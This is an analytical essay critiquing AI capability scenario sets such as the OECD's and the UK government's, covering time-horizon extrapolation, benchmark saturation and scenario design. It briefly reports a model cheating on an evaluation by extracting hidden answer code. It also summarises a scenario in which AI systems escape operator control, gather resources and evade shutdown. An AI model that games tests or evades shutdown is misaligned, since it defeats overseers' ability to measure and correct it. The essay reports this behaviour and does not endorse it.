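The dates are consistent with one another if the scenario means about 20 doublings. Without acceleration, each doubling takes seven months, so 20 take 140 months and end in 2037. But 20 doublings from 137 minutes give a task length of about 270 years, and the curve reaches the one-month limit after only 8.3 doublings. The dates therefore depend almost entirely on a part of the curve that Hobbs and colleagues themselves consider uninformative. They also do not quite match the scenario, which has 15.3 doublings by mid-2030 and reaches 20 at the end of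 that year. With 15.3 doublings, the date without acceleration would be 2034 instead of 2037.

Within the limit, the date at which AI would reach the calendar-month horizon varies by three years instead of ten. It would be September 2027 if doublings sped up by 30%, March 2029 at 10%, March 2030 at 3% and September 2030 at 0%.

The 2030 result still depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. If each doubling took over 12.5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite before mid-2030. The slowdown has no such threshold, so overestimating its ratio distorts the result less. Hobbs and colleagues chose 30% for the slowdown and 10% for the acceleration. If they had used 30% for the acceleration too, the accelerated curve would have ended in 2027.

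The OECD paper does not discuss how much its results depend on the seven-month doubling time, which is an average over 2019 to 2025. METR had already found that time horizons might have been doubling about every four months since 2024. At that rate, horizons would double 14 times by mid-2030, and the continued-progress curve would reach tasks of more than four years instead of 24 days. The accelerated curve starts with a doubling time of seven months and does not reach four months until 2028. Someone who takes the recent pace as the status quo would therefore see the OECD's accelerated scenario as starting slowly and finishing very fast.

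Using the longer average made sense because the faster trend rested on only seven frontier models, and METR thought it might reflect a one-time gain from training models to carry out many steps in a row. But the longer average is also uncertain, with METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time running from 166 to 240 days. By mid-2030, the shorter doubling time leads to a horizon of about 2,800 hours and the longer one to about 310 hours.

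The choice of tasks also affects the rate. When METR revised its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had not retested the oldest models.

### Seven kinds of task

Hobbs and colleagues applied the same rules to six other kinds of task, using data from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The last column of the table shows how long the accelerated curve takes to become infinite, which is always ten times the doubling time.

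| Kind of task | Horizon at the start (minutes) | Doubling time (months) | Printed for 2030 if progress slows | Printed for 2030 if progress continues | Months until the accelerated curve is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 | 2.5 | More than 1 month | 1 month | 25 |
| Mathematics | 119 | 2.9 | 17 days | More than 1 month | 29 |
| Computer use | 1.8 | 4 | 3 hours | More than 1 month | 40 |
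| Web navigation | 2.5 | 5 | 1 hour | 14 days | 50 |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 | 6 | 1 hour | 2 days | 60 |
| Software | 137 | 7 | 2 days | 24 days | 70 |
| Driving | 93 | 20 | 10 hours | 1 day | 200 |

For mathematics and web navigation, the printed figures fit a start date in early 2025, over five years before mid-2030. In five of the seven rows, the accelerated curve becomes infinite before mid-2030, so the formula gives no value for that date. Hobbs and colleagues print "more than 1 month" for these rows, which is true but doesn't show how far the extrapolation has gone.

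Even continued progress leads to strange results. The time horizon for mathematics doubles almost 22 times in 63 months and reaches about 780 years, although the underlying test, a mock version of an American school competition, has 15 questions and lasts three hours. The horizon for science questions reaches about 54,000 years. The printed "1 month" for continued progress must be missing a "more than", because otherwise the science horizon would be longer in the slowdown.

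A change of 10% or 30% per doubling has little effect on the driving horizon, because it doubles only about three times by 2030. The printed horizons are 3 hours in the stall, 10 hours in the slowdown, and 1 day in both of the faster scenarios. For continued progress, the formula gives only about 11 to 15 hours, depending on the start date, so the "1 day" seems to be rounded up. A transport ministry using these numbers would find little difference between continued and accelerated progress, far less than an education ministry would find for mathematics.

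These differences partly reflect how METR obtained the data. For driving, it used the average distance that Tesla's driver-assistance system covered before a human took over, as recorded by drivers and tracking apps. It converted that distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. Drivers may use the system mainly where they trust it, which would make it look more capable than it is. But METR thought that Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, was probably far ahead of Tesla, so the 20-month figure may describe Tesla's system better than it describes the frontier.

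A METR researcher estimated how long each mathematics question should take. For computer use, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR warned that any single benchmark's result was fairly noisy and put more weight on the overall pattern, in which no domain showed a clear slowdown.

### What the time horizon can measure

The curves make sense only if longer tasks are harder for AI. Hobbs and colleagues say METR's research focuses on tasks for which this is true, but METR found exceptions. Video length hardly affected success on questions about videos. The best models did almost as well on long science questions as on short ones, so METR could not reliably measure their horizons on the science questions in the OECD's table. This makes the 741 minutes at the top of that table one of the least reliable figures in the set.

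Some doublings may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. It uses a method from educational testing to estimate each task's difficulty from which systems solve it, and compares that difficulty with the time people needed. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

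This means that part of the past growth in horizons came easily. It does not refute the exponential trend, which Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge. The software curves start beyond the flat stretch, so they don't benefit from it. Computer use, web navigation and simulated robotics start at around 2 minutes. If they have a similar flat stretch, their first few doublings might come quickly and be a poor guide to later ones.

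A task's length also depends on who does it. When METR timed people on a small set of its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. AI performed about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the staff's times. If the same ratio held for long projects, the 585 hours on the "continue" curve would be about 30 to 120 hours of work for an experienced employee. Nobody has measured the gap for long projects, but it is probably smaller, because a newcomer has to learn the code only once.

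*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best on automatically scored tasks like METR's. METR found that AI did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. In METR's original paper, models also did worse on messier tasks, such as those in a changing environment, but they improved about as fast on these as on tidier tasks. This similar rate of improvement supports applying the trend to somewhat messier work, from a lower starting point. It is weaker evidence about jobs that involve colleagues, customers and competing goals, which METR's tasks leave out.

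A very long horizon is hard to define. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one. A ten-year task must be a single piece of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones, and few people ever do one alone. Every software curve except the stall also ends well beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably.

Hobbs and colleagues end their curves at one month because they assume that the time horizon stops being a useful indicator there. METR's original paper suggests a possible reason. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an AI system with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as they do. Task length might then no longer be the main obstacle. But this argument concerns a month of work, or 167 hours, while the curves end at a calendar month, or 730 hours. With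 a 167-hour cutoff, the "continue" scenario would reach the limit in June 2029 and have no software figure for 2030.

Hobbs and colleagues would probably accept many of these criticisms, since they call the exact projections illustrative and describe them as one input among many. That defence is fair for the nine capability scores, because no formula connects them to the time horizons. It works less well for the descriptions of what AI can do by itself, which move from tasks of hours to days and then a month, much as the software curves do. The rules fix the order of the four curves whatever the starting point, but the distances between them are unreliable. A policy that depends on whether AI can do a week's work or a year's work by 2030 therefore needs to be tested with more than one doubling time.

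## What happens when the starting point moves

All four of the OECD's trajectories start from the AI of 2025. This starting date and its capability level form the baseline. What terms such as "stall" and "continue" imply for 2030 depends on the baseline, because a rate of progress can be used to work out a later capability level only if the starting point is known.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the bottom of their range as a plateau at "approximately today's level". Their evidence on capabilities stops in October 2025, and their indicator scores describe late 2024. In this scenario, the best systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025. A reader in December 2026 will probably take "progress stalls" to mean that AI stays as it is in December 2026, but AI would have to get worse from that point to match the scenario.

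The stall scenario went out of date quickly. For software, its curve stops at a 50% time horizon of 4.6 hours, one doubling above GPT-5. By Cotra's account, the leading model had already reached about five hours in mid-January 2026, the month before the OECD published the paper.

### Software since GPT-5

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, a figure the UK government also cites. All the growing curves give about 4 hours for that month, six months after GPT-5's release. Even if the accelerated curve starts at GPT-5's release rather than in October 2025, it doesn't reach 12 hours until late 2026.

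This comparison makes the curves look worse than they were, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. The OECD's starting value of 137 minutes comes from METR's original set, while the 12 hours come from the enlarged set, on which GPT-5 itself has a horizon of 214 minutes. The table gives the curves in hours, starting from both 137 and 214 minutes, for February 2026 and for late June, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

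| Trajectory | February, from 137 minutes | February, from 214 minutes | June, from 137 minutes | June, from 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls (final level) | 4.6 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| Slows | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 9.6 |
| Continues | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Accelerates | 4.1 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 10.5 |

From the fairer starting value, the curves give about 6.5 hours for February. If the horizon also doubles every 131 days, the rate METR found for the period since 2023, the figure rises to just over 9 hours. Most of the surprise therefore came from a low starting value and a slow historical average. The remaining gap, from 9 hours to 12, is small compared with the measurement error. Understanding AI, a newsletter, concluded at the time that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

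The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours. That is above the OECD's stall level of 4.6 hours but below the 7.1 hours that the same rule gives with a starting point of 214 minutes, so this measurement alone doesn't quite rule out a stall from that starting point.

Later measurements are harder to interpret. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could solve almost all of it, so the estimates depend more on how analysts process the data. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

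Cheating affected the horizon estimate much more in June. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement.

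The 11.3 hours are close to all three growing curves when they start from the fairer value, while 71 hours would be far above them. Next to February's 12 hours, 11.3 might even look like a plateau. Results can level off this way when the best models complete nearly all of a test's tasks, whether or not those models are still improving.

Another problem is that the three growing curves in the June columns are within an hour of one another from either starting value. A precise measurement could have shown that the baseline was too low, but it could hardly have shown which growth rate was right.

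According to Newsroom America, METR reported in its November 2026 update that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that required judgement. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Mathematics, combined indices and real work

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, gives a much clearer result. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, so it can no longer show whether mathematical ability is still growing.

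The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this trouble by combining many benchmarks into one scale. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. One jump is weak evidence of acceleration, but the index shows no sign of a plateau.

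Evidence from inside Anthropic points to faster progress. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using Anthropic's own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The OECD's evidence also stops in October 2025. If the same ratio applied to time horizons, the doubling time would have nearly halved within a year. On the OECD's accelerated curve, it takes until 2028 to halve.

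Outsiders can't fully check this result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR has access only at the company's discretion, which puts it in a far weaker position than a bank examiner.

The result also depends on which models count as the frontier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public models alone would fit a single jump in progress with Claude Mythos and otherwise the same pace as before. That explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. A government that sees only public models could therefore conclude that progress is continuing, while a company that sees its own unreleased models concludes that progress is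 accelerating.

On real work, AI is less capable than the benchmarks suggest, but it is still improving. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. In March, they succeeded on only 23% of tasks half as long. So the length of task they could do at a given success rate at least doubled in about seven months, which matches or exceeds the OECD's rate for continued progress.

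Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the data from OpenAI and Google more pessimistically. Naam finds that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would imply, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. The analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

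These results are a good reason to start the curves for real work at a lower level, and perhaps to make them less steep. But they don't support the stall trajectory, because success rates on the same kinds of research task at least roughly doubled between March and October.

### Which plateaus are still possible

The combined evidence rules out a plateau at the 2025 level in software and mathematics, but not one that starts now. Progress in 2026 shows that the limits some experts expected did not take effect that year, but they could still do so before 2030.

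There are reasons to expect at least a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute and can no longer grow so quickly. A plateau could also be deliberate. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on all frontier developers to slow down voluntarily.

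Slow progress in robotics also remains possible, since none of the measures above tests robots. Better results in coding and mathematics are little evidence that the OECD's robotics scores for the two slower trajectories are too low.

### How fast forecasts have aged

The OECD's lower bound was too low, as were many other forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, and the general public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

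Forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models reached 94% by September.

A more recent forecast, of how well models do when they must answer without first reasoning in writing, went out of date even faster. Using data up to April 2026, researchers estimated that the time horizon for such answers would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then put that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because, once again, few of the tasks were hard enough to test the model, but a level expected around 2030 seems to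 have arrived within months.

This record suggests that the low end of a range will usually become outdated first. It is weaker evidence for moving the whole range upwards. The company leaders whom Todd scored overestimated progress, and if Naam is right, forecasters who extrapolated from benchmarks have also overestimated what AI can do in real work.

### How the UK raised its lower bound

GO-Science had the same problem with the scenarios it developed in 2023. In June 2026 the UK government published a new set with the same target year, 2030. The team broadly kept the method and the main uncertainties but rewrote all the scenarios and the evidence behind them.

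The new set scores capability in 2030 from 1 to 5, relative to the present. Even a 1 means AI systems "substantially more capable than those available today". In Slow Burn, one of the two scenarios with that score, progress slows only after 2028. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in fields where answers are easy to verify, while skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. Robots improve much less and still do specific, repetitive tasks in controlled settings such as factories.

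The UK scenarios leave out a plateau at the 2025 level, so officials don't have to plan for an outcome that progress in 2026 has ruled out. But the scenarios also leave out a plateau at the 2026 level and any general slowdown before 2028, which the evidence does not rule out.

That matters for plans that depend on further progress. Suppose a health service trains fewer radiologists because it expects AI to read most scans by 2030. AI becomes substantially more capable in every UK scenario, so the service could test its plan against all of them without considering who would read the scans if AI never improved beyond today's systems. The same problem applies to a plan to have future AI systems check other AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

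The government itself expects gains from AI to become the main source of the UK's continued productivity growth. Slow Burn partly tests this, because AI adds little to economic growth there. The main reasons in the scenario are limits on how people use AI, such as legal liability and public opposition, and AI's imperfect reliability. Ministers could respond with new liability rules or a public campaign, but neither would help much if the technology itself had stopped improving.

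A scenario in which AI capabilities stall at their late 2026 level would take little effort to add. It is also the easiest scenario to make realistic, since officials can try the systems it describes instead of imagining them.

### Keeping a set up to date

Re-basing means giving a scenario set a new starting date and level. How often this is necessary depends on how quickly the time horizon doubles. If it doubles every 131 days, it grows about sevenfold in a year, and it would have grown more than a hundredfold between the two UK sets. An agency that wanted to keep its software baseline within a factor of four of the current level would then have to update it about every nine months, or every 14 months if it used the OECD's doubling time of seven months.

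Rewriting everything that often would be a lot of work, since more than 70 experts contributed to the first UK set. But an agency could update the starting level and the lowest scenario every few months, and the full narratives less often. Each version should include the baseline date in its scenario names, as in "stall at the level of December 2026". Otherwise a department might say that its plan would work in a stall when it had tested the plan against a level that AI had already passed.

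Re-basing also requires consistent measurements. An agency that switched from METR's original tasks to the enlarged collection without adjusting for the change would have recorded a 56% improvement in GPT-5. The choice of starting date can also mislead. The UK government describes a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling about every three months. But GPT-4 had already reached four minutes when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and from that date the doubling time is nearly five months.

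Scenarios defined by outcomes in the target year depend less on the baseline. The UK team defined its scenarios this way so that new models would not soon make them outdated. The narratives include some of the timing that the short definitions lack. For example, in Take-Off, the fastest scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards.

However, outcomes can still arrive early. If AI matched most people at most cognitive tasks in 2027, both slow UK scenarios would be obsolete. The UK also groups its scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off relative to current trends, so they still have a baseline.

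Between revisions, officials can watch signposts, observable measures of which trajectory the world is on. A single time horizon is a poor signpost for the next year or so. Under the OECD's rules, the horizon for continued progress doesn't reach twice the horizon for slow progress until around the beginning of 2028, and the accelerated horizon takes slightly longer to reach twice the continued one. The error in a single model's measured horizon is often larger than this twofold gap.

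The doubling time should separate the trajectories sooner. After one year, the OECD's rules give a doubling time of 10.6 months if progress slows, 7 if it continues and 5.8 if it accelerates. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which is smaller than these differences. Estimating the doubling time still requires several models and tasks hard enough that the models cannot complete them all.

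No software benchmark can be the only signpost, because a government also needs to know about robots and ordinary office work. For each measure, it has to decide in advance how to score cheating and whether unreleased models count. Counting unreleased models requires the companies' cooperation or a legal duty to report. OpenAI itself argues that AI developers should have to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development.

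## How scenario sets are built and what a single capability axis leaves out

A scenario set can test a policy only against the things that vary between its scenarios. The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in the capability of frontier AI. The UK government's scenarios also differ in how widely people use AI, how secure it is, who has access to it, how many jobs it replaces and how well countries cooperate.

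### How the OECD built its four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues' literature review describes ten uncertainties. Six concern methods and abilities, such as whether larger models will keep improving and whether developers can make AI learn continually. The other four concern what goes into AI development: compute and data, better algorithms, AI's help with its own development, and wider conditions such as regulation, investment and public opinion.

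The team interviewed nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, and Jonas Sandbrink of the UK's AI Security Institute. Each expert answered the same eight questions. They described their main uncertainties about the best AI systems of 2030, the highest performance they expected, how much human involvement that performance would require, and what AI would still be unable to do. They also estimated how capable the most general system would be, gave evidence for and against their answers, and said whether different abilities would improve together. The last question was when, if ever, AI would surpass people at most things with little or no human input. The team did not ask who would use or control these systems, or how they would affect jobs and security.

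The team turned this material into scenarios by extending past trends and using standard foresight methods. These included horizon scanning, a search for early signs of change, and driver mapping, which identifies the forces that speed up or slow down a development and how they affect one another. Nine national delegations and the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures contributed comments.

The paper does not include a driver map, so readers can see which forces appear in each scenario but not how the team chose between combinations of them. If each of the ten uncertainties had just two outcomes, there would be 1,024 combinations. The OECD sorts them all by one result, the speed of progress. The paper treats the wider conditions, too, mainly as influences on that speed. For example, Hobbs and colleagues note that investors might spend less on AI if it is slow to raise productivity. They refer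 readers to an earlier OECD report on AI governance for a fuller treatment of these conditions.

### Morphological analysis

A team that varies several factors at once has to choose among many possible scenarios. In 2023, GO-Science made this choice with the help of morphological analysis, a method that lists every combination of outcomes and removes the inconsistent ones.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, applied the method to nine yes-or-no factors, three of which make a small example. The first is whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. The second is whether the American and Chinese governments are both running huge projects to gain a decisive lead over each other. The third is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. Together, these three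 factors make eight combinations.

| AI research at least three times as fast | Governments race | Binding agreement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Keep |
| No | No | Yes | Keep |
| No | Yes | No | Strike out |
| No | Yes | Yes | Strike out |
| Yes | No | No | Keep |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Strike out |

The think tank ruled out a race without faster AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI such a high priority without rapid gains. This removes two of the eight combinations. If the team also decided that a race and a binding agreement cannot coexist, that would remove only one more, because the first rule already excludes the other combination that includes both. Five would remain.

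Both rules are open to dispute. Governments might start a race because they expect AI to speed up research soon. Countries might also sign an agreement and then cheat, and one of the UK's 2026 scenarios includes growing suspicion that some have done so. The elimination therefore depends on political judgements, although the table makes it look mechanical.

Analysts usually check pairs of outcomes instead of whole combinations. This saves no work with the three yes-or-no factors here, which have 12 such pairs and only eight combinations. Nine such factors have 144 pairs and 512 combinations, and ruling out one pair eliminates a quarter of the combinations.

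Some contradictions involve three outcomes, so the think tank also checked groups of three. It ruled out a world with no binding agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors but the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. The last two conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but both can be true if it is Chinese, so the rule removes a possible future in which China leads.

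The think tank describes four such exclusions, which together leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team reduced these to ten main stories by grouping similar ones and judging which mattered most to policymakers. It also dropped some combinations it considered plausible. One was a world with powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but no large-scale misuse. The team dropped it because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy. But a government that tested a ban on open-weight models against the remaining combinations would probably find the ban useful, because the team had removed the cases in which it was unnecessary. One published scenario partly corrects this, since it has cheap, widely available open models and no catastrophe.

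### How the UK got from 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

In 2023, GO-Science listed 27 uncertainties from desk research and expert workshops. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly to the future and whose outcomes are unknown: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.

The team described two extremes for each of five factors, which makes 32 combinations. High capability meant an early form of AGI that could improve itself and act without human input, even in the physical world. Low capability meant gradual improvement in systems that respond to requests under human oversight. The team called these extremes "unrealistically binary" but needed them to keep the number of combinations manageable.

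Testing every outcome against every other involves 40 pairs. The team removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and experts then voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. The team wrote the full stories only after the vote, when it also restored the detail that the two extremes had left out.

Choosing scenarios for their variety makes sense for testing policies, but it means that the number of scenarios with a given outcome is not evidence of how likely that outcome is. GO-Science also deliberately left out futures that were mostly pleasant, so the fact that all five of its scenarios are troubling does not show that most possible futures are.

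The UK government separated job losses from adoption in its 2026 set, after reviewers commented on the first version. AI can spread widely without replacing many workers, so a single score for both would have been misleading. The team scored six factors from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. It seems to have revised the earlier scenarios rather than search all of these, since it matches four of the new ones to predecessors. It included the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks and opportunities better.

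| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for access means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and open-weight models are nearly as good as the best closed ones. Security covers deliberate misuse and AI that acts against its operators' wishes. As with capability, a low score is relative, so a 1 for adoption still means that people use AI widely.

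The scores are approximate. Slow Burn has a 3 for access in the scenario itself but a 2 in an annex that lists the changes since 2023.

Two scenarios share the slow capability trajectory and two share the middle one, so the set can show how the same AI might lead to different societies. It can't show this for Take-Off, which is the only scenario on its trajectory.

### Three other designs

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents a final set of five scenarios with two endings each. The main differences are whether AI-automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete.

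The two endings of the Plateau scenario differ greatly in the harm AI does. In "A bright winter", a last enormous training run disappoints, investors leave, and people gradually learn to use the AI they have. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival company then publishes a similar model, a research collective removes its safeguards, and criminals use the modified model to attack shops, logistics networks and local governments. AI is also more capable in the second ending, which may explain some of the extra harm, so the two endings don't clearly show one capability trajectory leading to different outcomes.

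The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, written for European decision-makers, is much closer to the OECD's approach. It covers three years and describes three futures that differ only in the speed of capability progress: a plateau, a continued pace and an acceleration. The institute calls them projections of technology, not full scenarios. It assumes some constraints in all three, such as slow public procurement and Europe's dependence on foreign chips and cloud services, then examines the effects in ten areas, including jobs, health and education.

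The institute recognises that outcomes depend on how society responds, but it gives each speed of AI progress only one main pattern of adoption. When progress accelerates, for example, competition forces companies in exposed industries to adopt AI quickly. The scenarios do not explore what would happen if AI improved very fast and most companies hesitated to adopt it.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) adds workforce readiness as a second axis alongside AI capability. Its four scenarios combine exponential or incremental AI progress with widespread or only partial readiness.

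| | Workforce widely ready | Workforce readiness limited |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI progress | Supercharged Progress | The Age of Displacement |
| Incremental AI progress | Co-Pilot Economy | Stalled Progress |

The grid is easy to understand and includes every combination, so nobody has to decide which to leave out. But it can vary only two factors, so cyberattacks, open-weight models and international rivalry can appear in the stories without being varied across the grid.

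The Forum's labels can confuse anyone who also uses the OECD's set. In the Forum's Stalled Progress scenario, AI improves steadily but the hoped-for prosperity stalls. A company that equated this with the OECD's stall would wrongly plan for AI capabilities to stall.

### Who chooses the experts

Each team's choice of experts affected what its scenarios cover. Hobbs and colleagues selected their nine interviewees, eight from universities and one from a government institute, for their knowledge of computer science or robotics. The interviewees were well placed to judge what AI might be able to do, but would have had less authority on wages, diplomacy or crime. This was a reasonable choice for interviews that were only about capability, but the same panel would be poorly suited to judging whether a policy would work.

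The World Economic Forum consulted chief strategy officers and others from its business networks, and its second factor is something companies worry about and can influence. Thirteen British departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the UK government's 2026 scenario set. The government's outside advisers included economists as well as AI researchers, and its set covers more subjects than any other.

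Teams also disagree about whether to include people from the AI industry. The Centre for Future Generations excluded anyone with direct industry ties from its group of 20 experts, to keep commercial interests out. The UK government took advice from Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Company staff have a stake in how governments view AI, but they may also have seen systems that outsiders have not. A team could invite them to give evidence about capability and let others decide which scenarios to keep.

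The teams also share people. Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who both worked on the OECD paper, contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' set, and Hobbs advised the UK team in 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence advised both teams. Some overlap is expected among specialists, and sharing lessons probably improved the sets. But it also makes agreement between the sets weaker evidence that a future is plausible than agreement between groups that had worked separately.

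The public had a smaller role. GO-Science commissioned a study of public views on its first five scenarios, but the study was smaller and quicker than GO-Science would have liked. Participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, and they agreed that safety mattered more than capability.

### Why speed alone is a poor test

The participants' view points to the central objection to the OECD's design, which is that a policy can fail for reasons largely unrelated to how fast AI improves. The argument depends on four claims.

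Governments make AI policy largely because of the good and harm AI can do, and they care about capability mainly as a cause of both. Some policies, though, depend on capability directly. If a law requires safety tests once models pass a certain level, for example, the speed of progress determines when the law begins to apply. But the tests are still meant to prevent harm, so knowing when the law begins to apply is not enough to judge whether it works.

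The good and harm AI does must depend on more than its capability. Adoption is the clearest case, since it can keep growing even if capability stalls. It also has plenty of room to grow. The UK government reports that about one in four firms used AI as of 2026, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms used it.

A single capability axis also leaves out access, security and international cooperation. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and block an attacker. Once it publishes the model for anyone to download, others can remove the safeguards, and the company cannot take the model back. International cooperation affects whether countries apply the same safety standards or neglect them to get ahead.

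The objection also requires these factors to be at least partly independent of capability. If adoption, security and the rest always rose or fell with capability, one axis could represent them all. The UK's paired scenarios are useful here because their descriptions of AI are almost the same.

In both the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, AI is about as good as a competent human assistant on clearly defined tasks. In Slow Burn, limits on its use keep the economic gains small, and defences against cyberattacks generally keep up. In Open Frontier, businesses adapt cheap open-weight models to their own needs, and the economy grows considerably. Criminals and hostile states use the same kind of model to automate attacks that last for weeks. Operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

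The scenarios in the other pair differ most in their effects on work. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment is stable, and wages grow as they did in the early 2000s. In Transformation Economy, companies automate many remote jobs outright, unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

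The scores of Slow Burn and Open Frontier on the five factors other than capability differ by a total of 9 points, while those of Slow Burn and Augmented Growth differ by 7. Transformation Economy differs by 10 points from the scenario it is paired with, but by 6 from Take-Off. These totals are crude, because a point on one scale may matter much more than a point on another, but they suggest that sorting these scenarios by capability does not group the most similar societies together.

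The pairs are limited as evidence because the UK team wrote the stories to be different. They show that experts find such differences plausible, but not that the differences are likely. Capability also isn't quite constant. AI reaches its final level in 2029 in Transformation Economy and "by 2030" in Augmented Growth, and an earlier arrival would leave workers less time to adapt.

The last claim is that the differences are large enough to change which policies work. Requiring developers to build safeguards into their models could work reasonably well in Slow Burn, but in Open Frontier anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded models, and Western rules have little influence on the leading Chinese suppliers. Funding retraining from income tax is easier in Augmented Growth, where wages are rising and relatively few people need the help, than in Transformation Economy, where demand for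 retraining rises sharply just as income tax revenue falls.

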